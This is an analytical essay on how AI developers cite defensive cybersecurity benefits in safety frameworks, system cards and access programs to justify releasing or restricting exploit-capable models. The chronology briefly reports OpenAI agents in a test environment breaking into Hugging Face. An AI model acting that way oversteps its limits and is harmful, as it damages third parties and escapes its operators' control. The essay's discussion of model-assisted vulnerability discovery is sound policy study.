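# How frontier AI developers use defensive benefits to justify release and access decisions

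## What developers claim and where release decisions are recorded

Companies that train the most capable AI models often claim that a new model will help people protect themselves against attacks, accidents or disease. They cite these defensive-benefit claims when deciding whether to release a model and who may use it. Many of the claims concern cybersecurity, because recent models have become very good at finding flaws in software, and others concern biology.

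On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and its most cyber-capable at the time, and opened an access program for people who work in security. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that the program aimed to "unlock the full defensive potential" of such capabilities while reducing the risk of misuse. The claim supported two decisions. Ordinary users got a model trained to refuse clearly malicious requests, with automated monitors to detect suspicious activity. Security professionals who passed identity and trust checks got more room for risky work, and research teams could ask for still more permissive models. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits for its models to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

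Part of OpenAI's reasoning was that it expected many providers to offer models with similar skills soon, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. OpenAI wanted defenders to have its tools first.

On the same day, OpenAI described the same skills as a hazard. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which covers the model's tests, risks and safeguards, OpenAI treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity, a level at which its own policy calls for extra protection. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but it could not rule this out and chose to be cautious.

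### Dual-use capability

The two descriptions are compatible because finding software flaws is a dual-use capability, meaning it serves both attack and defense. OpenAI gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer might send it before repairing the code, but an intruder might send the same words with stolen code. The model would receive identical text from both, and that text doesn't prove whose code it is or what the sender will do with the answer.

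When a request could come from either a programmer or an intruder, blocking it turns the programmer away, but answering it could help the intruder. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, accepts that its public models will turn some programmers away. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), it explained that these models block most cyber work and that it was still trying to reduce the number of harmless coding requests blocked by mistake. Better filters would ease the problem, but they are hard to build. When Anthropic widened access to its Mythos model in June 2026, it wrote that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release at that level and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. Developers therefore have a reason to check the person making a request as well as the request itself.

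### From discovery to installation

Once someone has found a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, which is a method or piece of code that uses the flaw to break in. Defenders have several more steps to complete, and they depend on other people for most of them.

Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Such a flaw is a zero-day until the people who could fix it learn about it. Discovery includes checking that the flaw is real, because people and code-scanning programs also report errors that turn out to be harmless.

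The finder then reports the flaw, usually through coordinated disclosure: they tell the software's maintainers privately and publish the details only after a fix exists or a fixed delay has run out. OpenAI did this after using its model GPT-5.6-Cyber to find a serious flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Its researchers validated the finding and then reported it to Google, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. For flaws that still had no fix when it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic also published a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from a text) of the details. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic releases the text, anyone can check it against the hash to confirm that Anthropic had the details on the earlier date.

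The maintainers then write, test and release patches, and they may patch fewer flaws than were found. In an early research campaign with GPT-6 Cyber, a later OpenAI model, researchers found 81 previously unknown flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser that Mozilla rated high severity. Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that Mozilla had shipped fixes for many of them by the model's launch in November 2026.

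The last step is installation, which neither the finder nor the maintainer controls. A patch protects only the machines whose owners have installed it. Attackers can also compare the new code with the old to find the flaw, so releasing a patch may put machines that nobody updates at greater risk.

Finding many flaws can therefore improve protection only slightly. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged this in October, six months after it first gave outside organizations access to Mythos Preview. It wrote that its partners had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet brought "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk", and it contrasted the ease of finding flaws with the work that follows, starting with verification.

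### Where developers make the claim

Defensive-benefit claims turn up in four kinds of document, and the developer's commitment differs a good deal from one to the next.

The most formal document on release decisions is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it assesses severe risks and what it requires before release. OpenAI first published its own, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. It later explained that it wanted a guide for identifying progress in capability and planning its response. The framework has two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical, and OpenAI commits to stronger safeguards at each. The commitment is to a procedure in which OpenAI runs or commissions the tests, and its own Safety Advisory Group and leadership review the results. A framework's wording determines whether a benefit to defenders may count in that procedure, and the wording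 varies between companies.

A system card accompanies a particular model and commits the developer to factual statements about what it tested and found. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI based the High rating on three tests: breaking into prepared targets to retrieve a hidden string, finding and exploiting real flaws in web applications, and carrying out a multi-step attack on a simulated network. The model was the first to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three. It succeeded 90% of the time on the web-application test, compared with 87% for its predecessor. In the same card, OpenAI stated that it aims to make these capabilities as easily available as possible to defenders, but all three tests measure attack skill, and none measures whether a defender with the model fixes anything sooner.

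Launch posts reach the widest audience and contain the boldest language. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, the program through which it gave Mythos Preview to organizations that look after critical software, it said defenders could gain a "durable advantage," a phrase too vague to hold the company to. In the same post, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations, and a public report within 90 days on what it had learned and which fixes it could disclose. These promises are more useful to later readers because they include sums or dates that readers can check.

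The terms of an access program mostly bind the user. OpenAI's verified users must still follow its usage policies, and the program prohibits stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and testing systems destructively or without authorization. Participants in Google's equivalent, the Fairwind Program, agree to give access only to their internal security, incident-response and penetration-testing staff and to use protections such as multi-factor authentication (Flynn, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, 2026). The developer's obligations tend to be lighter. When Google reserved an earlier cyber model for governments and trusted partners, it published neither its selection criteria nor a date for general release, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026).

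One post can mix these registers. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI cited safeguards as the reason it considered GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level, safe enough to release under its framework. Later in the post, it called helping defenders find and fix flaws a "central pillar" of its safety approach. A quick reader could take this as another reason for judging the model safe enough to release, and OpenAI did not say how much weight, if any, it gave this benefit in that judgment.

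### Who gets the model

The strictest access choice for a developer with a dual-use model is to withhold it from everyone outside the company. OpenAI did this temporarily with Astra, delaying parts of the model's development and release by several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections.

A developer can give a model to partners it picks. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026, when it announced that it had no plans to make the model generally available. It named 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and extended access to more than 40 other organizations.

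A developer can also give users who apply and pass a check a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets, which is usually called trusted access. In April 2026 OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams this way. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do toward verifying who uses them.

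A general release with safeguards goes further. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. The model blocks some high-risk requests in cybersecurity and biology and passes them to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative, so some legitimate security work would also go to Opus 4.8.

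At the open end, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work. Anyone can then run and alter the model. The developer can no longer check identities or monitor use and, unlike with the other options on the list, cannot withdraw access later. A skilled user can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

Companies often make several of these choices for one model. OpenAI released Astra to the public in its default configuration, but initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to admit more defenders later. The statement "OpenAI released Astra" omits which users got which version, which is most of what readers need to judge a defensive claim.

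Developers can also make money from restricted access. Once the free credits ran out, Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing participants $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million received. In *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, Axios remarked that selective access lets both companies limit dangerous capabilities to trusted users while still selling them. A commercial motive is a reason to ask for evidence beyond the company's word, though it does not make a claim of defensive benefit false.

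### Chronology, 2025 to 2026

- **Summer 2025:** Google promotes Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches software for unknown flaws, as a way of giving defenders an edge, in *A summer of security*.
- **December 2025:** OpenAI announces that it is planning as though each new model could reach High cyber capability, in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*.
- **February 5, 2026:** OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex and opens Trusted Access for Cyber.
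- **April 7, 2026:** Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing.
- **April 14, 2026:** OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted users. A limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber follows on May 7, with *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).
- **June 2, 2026:** Anthropic admits 150 more organizations to Glasswing, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) records.
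- **June 9, 2026:** Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and offers Claude Mythos 5 to users of its restricted program.
- **July 2026:** Google DeepMind (2026) announces Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber on July 21. In the same month, Riley notes, OpenAI agents running in a test environment break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
- **August 2026:** OpenAI launches GPT-5.6-Cyber with two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.
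- **September 2026:** Google opens the Fairwind Program on September 2. OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra the next day, with *Safety overview* (2026). Later in the month Google launches Gemini 4 Argon, with vetted defenders first in line.
- **October 6, 2026:** Anthropic moves Glasswing members into an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three access tiers.
- **November 5, 2026:** OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rates Critical, for a small number of approved customers. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, attributes the limit to concern that the model could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands.

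### Questions to put to a claim

1. Does the developer's safety framework let benefits count toward a release decision, and did they count in this one?
2. Which argument is the developer making? It may hold that defensive use lowers the risk itself because defenders fix flaws before attackers can use them (the hardening argument), that benefits justify a risk that remains (the offset argument), or that others will soon have the capability and defenders should have it first (the head-start argument).
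3. What evidence supports the benefit, and does it extend to patches that people have installed or stop at flaws found?
4. Who received the model, in which version and on what terms?
5. If the claim concerns biology, what would a defender do with the model, and how long would it take before anyone was safer?
6. Does the developer argue that it can detect and ban attackers only because it keeps the model closed, and do its published threat reports bear that out?
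7. Did the developer deliver the credits, reports and access that it promised?
8. Did a government change who could use the model?
9. What did reviewers outside the company conclude, and how much were they able to examine?

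## Finding where safety frameworks let benefits count

Anthropic's safety framework has a clause under which benefits can justify a risk. OpenAI's has no such clause, although its chief executive may accept a remaining risk and the framework does not limit the reasons. A model's help to defenders can therefore count formally in Anthropic's procedure, but in OpenAI's it counts formally only if it makes an attack less likely.

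Both frameworks rely on two measures of risk. Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for a developer's safeguards. Marginal risk is the risk a developer's model adds to what other available models already pose. A company with weak safeguards has a high residual risk, but its marginal risk may be low if anyone can get an equally dangerous model elsewhere.

### How to read a framework

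The first step is to identify which version of a safety framework applied, because companies revise them often. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and a ninth took effect in July 2026. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, version 3.1 had been in force for five days. Fable 5, released in June, came under version 3.3.

Searching a safety framework for the word "benefit" turns up mostly introductory passages. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduces cybersecurity as a capability that can help protect vulnerable systems but can also enable large-scale attacks. That description explains why OpenAI builds such models, but it doesn't determine whether a particular model is released. The decision rule comes later, in the list of what OpenAI's reviewers must consider before a launch. Benefits have a formal role at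 that stage only if they are on that list.

A reader also needs to check the passage that names who makes the final decision, because that person may have more freedom than the reviewers. The passage on what happens when a competitor releases something dangerous needs checking too, because a company is most likely to allow itself weaker safeguards there. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have also published frameworks, which a reader can check in the same way.

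### Anthropic's risk-benefit determination

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. It requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all of its publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. Each report must give the absolute risk that remains after safeguards for each kind of threat, and assess the overall risk. It must also include a "risk-benefit determination", which explains whether Anthropic believes the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits" and, if so, why.

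This gives Anthropic fairly wide latitude to count defensive benefits. Suppose a model still poses some risk of a very damaging attack with all its safeguards in place, while defenders are using it to repair thousands of flaws. Anthropic could acknowledge the risk and still conclude that the repairs justify it, without having to show that they made that attack any less likely.

The policy gives no method for reaching such a conclusion. Anthropic must describe its threat models, report its test results, list its safeguards and discuss how well they work, but for benefits it only has to give its reasons. The policy sets no unit of measurement or standard of evidence for benefits, and it doesn't specify whether finding a flaw counts for as much as fixing one. Each report must also review the period since the last one. The topics it must cover include changes to safeguards and missed safety goals,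 but not whether the benefits in the previous report arrived. Readers would have to compare successive reports to find out.

Timing also weakens the clause, because Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every new model. If it publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks, but the policy does not require that analysis to include a risk-benefit determination. A model can therefore reach the public months before Anthropic has to explain in writing why the benefits justify the risks. The policy also does not define "publicly deployed", so it is unclear whether a model offered only to chosen partners has to appear in a Risk Report at all.

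#### When marginal risk is part of the case

A second clause applies when Anthropic has determined that AI systems like its own are imposing a high absolute risk across the industry and is justifying its decision to go ahead partly with a marginal risk analysis. Anthropic uses that term to mean the argument that its own systems pose relatively little risk given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

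Anthropic must then publish four more things:

- what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- the benefits, if any, of keeping its existing models or of advancing the frontier
- what it has done to warn the public and to encourage regulation

The benefits analysis in Anthropic's policy covers more than defensive benefits. The policy's examples are Anthropic's mission and its ability to contribute to safety research and policy, which are both benefits of Anthropic remaining a leading developer. Help for defenders would also fit, but so would many other benefits, so readers need to check which one Anthropic is using to justify a decision.

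Anthropic explains this clause in the policy's introduction. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing its models' absolute risk to an acceptable level regardless of what other companies did. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen. The argument has some force, but it also gives Anthropic more reason to proceed the worse its competitors behave.

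#### Who approves the decision

Experts at Anthropic draft the Risk Report, and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any release plans. Afterwards they inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help oversee the company.

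If marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. The benefits analysis is required when the justification rests even "partly" on marginal risk, so a case could require the analysis but not the approval. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls on how to interpret the policy, so whether the role was "major" may well be decided by one of the two people who would otherwise have sole authority over the decision.

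Outside checks on the determination are limited. Anthropic must obtain an external review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers models that have crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers may dispute any key claim, which would include a claim about benefits. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. That party could confirm that Anthropic made a risk-benefit determination, but it isn't asked to judge whether the determination was right.

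There are also two situations in which benefits cannot substitute for safety, both involving models that have crossed the threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and it must delay until it does or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make such an argument, it must match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary.

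### Why the thresholds did not decide access to Mythos

Anthropic lists four capability thresholds in the policy:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- substituting for the scarce experts needed to develop new ones
- being in a position to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely
- automating research in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security

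None of them concerns cyber operations, so no level of skill at breaking into computers would by itself make a model cross a threshold.

The same was true when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. The policy's change log shows that no revision from version 3.1 to version 3.4 added or removed a cyber threshold. The thresholds therefore did not require Anthropic to keep the model from the public because of its hacking skills, but Anthropic was still free to do so. Five days before the Mythos announcement, it had clarified in version 3.1 that it could take measures such as pausing development whenever it thought them appropriate, even where the policy did not require them.

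In this sense the restriction was voluntary, and it may have been the more cautious choice. But because it was voluntary, there was no published rule for ending it. When Anthropic later admitted more organizations, readers had no cyber threshold to check to see which safeguards the wider access required.

A Risk Report can still cover cyber risk, because the four thresholds set only the minimum it must cover. Anthropic must also state how it chose the threats it assessed. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which a large enough cyberattack might cause. A reader evaluating a claim about cyber benefits can check whether Anthropic assessed the threat of such an attack. If it didn't, it has weighed those benefits only against other dangers.

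Anthropic has also planned to consider benefits when deciding who gets weaker restrictions. In October 2024 it described a process for vetting partners whose work required adjusting the usual safeguards, which would judge them on their trustworthiness and "the beneficial nature of their use-case". The plan was not binding and focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Version 3.4 keeps exemptions for trusted users among the protections against known chemical and biological weapons, but does not repeat the benefit criterion.

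### OpenAI's thresholds and its test for release

OpenAI's framework lists cybersecurity, along with biological and chemical capabilities and AI self-improvement. It covers only what OpenAI calls severe harm, which means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as High if the model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. A model could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. In general, High means that a model significantly increases existing dangers. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing such a model, and must protect it from theft during development.

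Critical capability is a step further, to a kind of threat with no ready precedent. A model reaches it in cybersecurity by meeting either of two conditions:

- With suitable tools, it can find flaws and develop working zero-day exploits, of every level of severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

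At this level, OpenAI needs safeguards during development too, even if it doesn't plan a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore says that the framework required safeguards for the company's internal use of Astra.

Both definitions describe what an attacker could do, or what the model could do alone. A model's usefulness to defenders does not affect its level.

#### What the reviewers consider

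For a model at either level, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, assesses whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The group considers the model's capability, the associated risks, the safeguards and their effectiveness, and the baseline risk from models that other developers have already released, but benefits are not among the listed factors. It can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or different conditions of release. None of these options lets the group recommend release on the grounds that the benefits outweigh a risk the safeguards have not sufficiently minimized.

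In the earlier example, a model leaves some chance of a very damaging attack while defenders use it to repair thousands of flaws. The group would ask whether that chance is small enough. The repairs would matter if they made the attack less likely, for example by closing the holes an attacker would need. OpenAI's description of the High threshold leaves some room for this argument, since the danger it names is that automation may upset the current balance between attack and defense. Someone could claim that a particular release shifts the balance toward defense, but they would have to show an effect on the risk, and a count of satisfied users or discovered flaws wouldn't do that.

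In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post announcing the current version, OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. Under the framework, for each way that severe harm could occur, OpenAI identifies safeguards, a way to measure how well each one works, and how effective each must be. The framework gives no figure for the total risk that may remain. It also has no comparable method for benefits, which the "sufficiently minimize" test leaves out.

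#### Where defensive use appears

Defensive use does come up in the framework, in two places where a quick reader could mistake it for a benefit that offsets risk.

When a model reaches High in cybersecurity, the guidelines call for OpenAI to contribute to better policies and tools for cyberdefense. This extra task comes with the dangerous capability, and doing it does not excuse OpenAI from the others, which include security controls and safeguards against misuse.

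Under the framework, "trust-based access" can also count as a safeguard. OpenAI may argue that the people who get a model will not use it to cause severe harm, citing identity checks, existing relationships with customers, limits on use and gradual expansion. Any good the users do doesn't count toward this safeguard, which requires only that they be unlikely to do harm. A vetted company that fixed no flaws would satisfy it as well as one that fixed hundreds.

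#### Who makes the final decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks". Leadership also appoints the group's members and can decide without the group's participation. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

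The framework does not say on what grounds leadership may accept a residual risk, so an executive could accept one because of the model's value to defenders. This is the most likely way for benefits to affect a release at OpenAI, and outsiders would have trouble detecting it. OpenAI partly addresses this by promising to publish its reasoning for major deployment decisions, along with any other context about a model's development or capabilities that was decisive. If defensive value tipped a decision, it should appear in that reasoning. For Astra, OpenAI gave its safeguards as the reason the release was acceptable.

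#### When a competitor releases a dangerous model

OpenAI's rule on marginal risk is tighter than Anthropic's. OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections, but it must first rigorously confirm the release. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

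OpenAI's expectation in February 2026 that many providers would soon offer similar cyber skills may have been a good reason to get tools to defenders early, but a forecast is not enough to justify weaker safeguards under this rule. The rule also doesn't require OpenAI to analyze benefits, because its conditions concern the level of risk and what the company discloses.

### Changes to OpenAI's framework since August 2026

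The current version of OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, when OpenAI had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. The framework gives examples of adequate safeguards only for High capability. For Critical capability, it requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

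OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, said the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra and was pausing internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed a broader approach and "will evolve" the framework. The changes it described concerned monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and the security of OpenAI's research systems, and it proposed no role for benefits.

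When OpenAI concluded on September 1 that Astra was Critical, its first model at that level, it used the definition and test from its 2025 framework. The test relied on the phrase "sufficiently minimize", but the framework's examples of what would satisfy that phrase only went up to High. Readers can assess the added safeguards that OpenAI described, but they can't compare them with a standard for Critical models in the 2025 framework.

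The revision was slow to arrive. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, is about structured, evidence-based arguments that a training run is safe enough to continue. At that point, the company was still working on a framework to codify its safety practices for training. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, still sorts its tests by the High and Critical levels.

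### The legal framework in California and Europe

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators. It shows how the company meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU AI Act. OpenAI (2026) explained that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

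The bar for harm is much lower in this second document, which covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or to $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage and killed nobody would meet that bar, but would be far too small to count as severe harm under the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI sorts cyber capability into three tiers here. In the first, a model offers help equivalent to public resources, or material technical assistance with known attack methods. The second resembles High but adds that the model gives substantial help to small organizations. The third repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word.

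OpenAI's rule for release is based only on residual risk. The company considers the scale and probability of harm, whether its safeguards are sufficient, and an appropriate safety margin. If the residual risk is above an acceptable level, it does not deploy the model unless added safeguards reduce the risk enough. It must also record why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might undermine that justification. The framework mentions benefits only in general remarks in its introduction.

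OpenAI designed this document to meet the baseline requirements of both legal regimes, so its omission of benefits is decent evidence that the company's lawyers do not think either regime requires it to weigh them. The omission is weaker evidence about whether a developer may weigh them voluntarily. OpenAI does not quantify "acceptable" risk, and a company could let a model's usefulness influence how much risk it accepts, but it would still have to defend that level as acceptable.

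Anthropic also keeps legal compliance separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense. It addresses statutory definitions, including California's, in other documents. Its risk-benefit determination is therefore a commitment under its own voluntary policy and does not describe what the law allows.

### Comparison of the clauses

| Framework | Clause | Can benefits change the outcome? | Method for measuring benefits | Who decides |
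|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Risk-benefit determination in each Risk Report | Yes, they can justify a risk that remains | None | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Benefits analysis when industry-wide risk is high and marginal risk is part of the case | Yes, including the benefits of Anthropic staying at the frontier | None | As above; the board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if marginal risk plays a major role |
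| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Only by lowering the risk, though leadership may accept residual risk on grounds the framework does not limit | None | Chief executive or a designee, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Adjusting safeguards after a competitor's release | Only by keeping overall risk from rising meaningfully | None | As above |
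| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Residual risk must be within acceptable levels | No stated role; excess risk calls for more safeguards | None | As above; the board of OpenAI Ireland oversees risk for EU purposes |

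## Working out which argument a developer is making

Suppose a company writes that its new model has found hundreds of serious flaws, that attackers will have similar tools within months, that security teams are tired of refusals, and that it is therefore releasing the model to everyone. Launch posts often combine reasons like these, but each belongs to a different argument. Besides hardening, offset and head start, developers also argue that refusals hinder legitimate defenders. The four arguments need different evidence, and some cannot support a broad release even if every premise is true.

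### Hardening

A developer making the hardening argument has to believe that defenders using the model will find flaws that attackers would otherwise have exploited, that the fixes will reach people's machines before attackers do, and that the release will help attackers less than those fixes hurt them. If all of this is true, successful attacks become rarer, which is a good reason for even a broad release. If attackers would gain too much from open access, the same reasoning may still support a restricted release. The argument would fail if evidence showed that successful attacks were more common than they would have been without the release.

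Security researchers were disputing the first of these beliefs long before AI models could find flaws. Eric Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005) found no strong evidence that discovering flaws noticeably reduced the number left to find. If software contains so many flaws that attackers rarely find the same ones as defenders, then a fix prevents few attacks, and publishing it shows attackers where to look. The best reply was Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006), which found that people reported flaws in OpenBSD's oldest code less often over the years. This suggests that sustained repair can deplete a program's flaws, at least in a carefully maintained system.

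### A break-even example

Hardening can require many fixes, as an invented example shows. Suppose attackers could use 1,000 flaws, each with a 2% chance of being exploited in a given year, so 20 exploitations are expected. A developer then releases a model to everyone. Defenders use it to find 400 of the flaws and patch 60, but attackers use it too, which raises the chance for each remaining flaw to 2.5%. The expected number of exploitations rises to 940 × 2.5%, or 23.5.

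The developer could truthfully announce 400 discoveries while attacks rose by more than a sixth. At a 2.5% chance of exploitation each, 800 unfixed flaws would produce the original 20 exploitations, so defenders need to fix 200 flaws, half of those they found, to break even. In general, the share of all flaws they need to fix is one minus the ratio of the old chance of exploitation to the new one. If the release doubled the chance to 4%, they would need to fix 500, so patching all 400 they found would not be enough.

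With the chance at 2.5%, the patch rate determines the result:

- Patching 15% of the 400 discoveries gives 23.5 exploitations a year.
- Patching 25% gives 22.5.
- Patching 50% gives 20.
- Patching all of them gives 15.

Developers usually publish the number of vulnerabilities discovered and sometimes the number patched, but how much AI helps attackers matters just as much and is harder to measure. The security company Rapid7 found AI use in only 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter of 2026 (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). This may mean that attackers' use of AI has risen only slightly so far, or that investigators often can't tell when an attacker has used it.

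A defender of the release could raise a serious objection to the example because attackers do not choose flaws at random. In an analysis for Microsoft, *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) found that real attacks concentrate on a small subset of known flaws. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 flaws each have an 11% chance of exploitation and the other 900 each have a 1% chance, which still makes 20 exploitations a year. The release again raises every chance by a quarter. If all 60 patches go to the 100 attractive flaws, exploitations fall to 16.75, and the release passes the test easily. If all 60 go to the others, exploitations rise to 24.25. A developer with a low patch count can therefore make a good case for hardening, but it needs to show that attackers would have targeted the flaws its partners fixed.

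Nor would 200 patches be enough on their own to justify opening up a restricted model. A developer could wait until vetted defenders had fixed 200 flaws, release the model to everyone, and correctly claim that attacks were no more common than at the start. But if it had kept the restriction, only 2% of the remaining 800 flaws would have been exploited each year, which is 16 exploitations instead of 20. Hardening supports the wider release only if the release leads to enough additional fixes to offset those four extra exploitations a year.

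### Offset

A developer making the offset argument can accept that attacks will rise to 23.5. It must show that the gains from the release outweigh the 3.5 extra exploitations, and that a safer form of release would not bring most of the same gains. The gains could be anything of value, such as cheaper security audits or saved programmer time. This argument can support a broad release even when hardening fails. It does not hold if, for example, nearly all of the gains come from a few hundred organizations that the developer could have vetted.

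Under the offset argument, the people who gain may not be the people who are attacked. A software company might save a great deal on audits, while one of the extra break-ins hits a hospital that can't afford to replace its old machines. The hospital gets no benefit unless someone passes the gains on. Under the hardening argument, the hospital should be safer too, because there are fewer attacks overall.

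Economists have long argued over whether such a trade is acceptable. Under the Kaldor–Hicks test, named after two economists who proposed versions of it in 1939, a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never pay. The obvious objection is that hypothetical compensation doesn't help the hospital. The best answer is that almost every useful policy, including new roads and medicines, leaves somebody worse off, so a rule against creating losers would block nearly all of them. I would accept that answer from a public body that has measured both sides and is accountable to the people affected. It is less convincing when the developer weighs the benefits and harms itself, sells the product and publishes no figures.

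Readers should note which argument the developer made at launch, because a rise in attacks caused by the release would refute a hardening claim but not an offset claim. A developer that promises fewer attacks and later responds to a rise by pointing to productivity has switched arguments and needs evidence for the new one.

### Head start

A developer making the head-start argument must believe that attackers will soon have a comparable capability whatever the developer does, that it can keep the model away from them in the meantime, and that defenders will complete useful fixes before attackers catch up. These premises support a restricted release now and a delay before any general one, because giving the model to everyone on the first day would let attackers start at the same time as defenders.

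The forecast that competitors will catch up changes the baseline. In the example, if another company's model would raise the chance of exploitation to 2.5% anyway, doing nothing leads to 25 exploitations a year instead of 20. Sixty patches bring that down to 23.5, which is better than 25 but worse than 20. The result therefore supports a head-start argument but not a hardening argument, and a developer can make a weak record look better just by making the forecast.

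This is reasoning from marginal risk, and it has a respectable basis in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). In that paper, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that analysts should compare an open model's risks with those of existing technology and account for existing defenses. They found that much of the earlier research had not made this comparison properly. But they were comparing models with tools that people already had, while a head-start claim usually depends on tools that someone is expected to have later.

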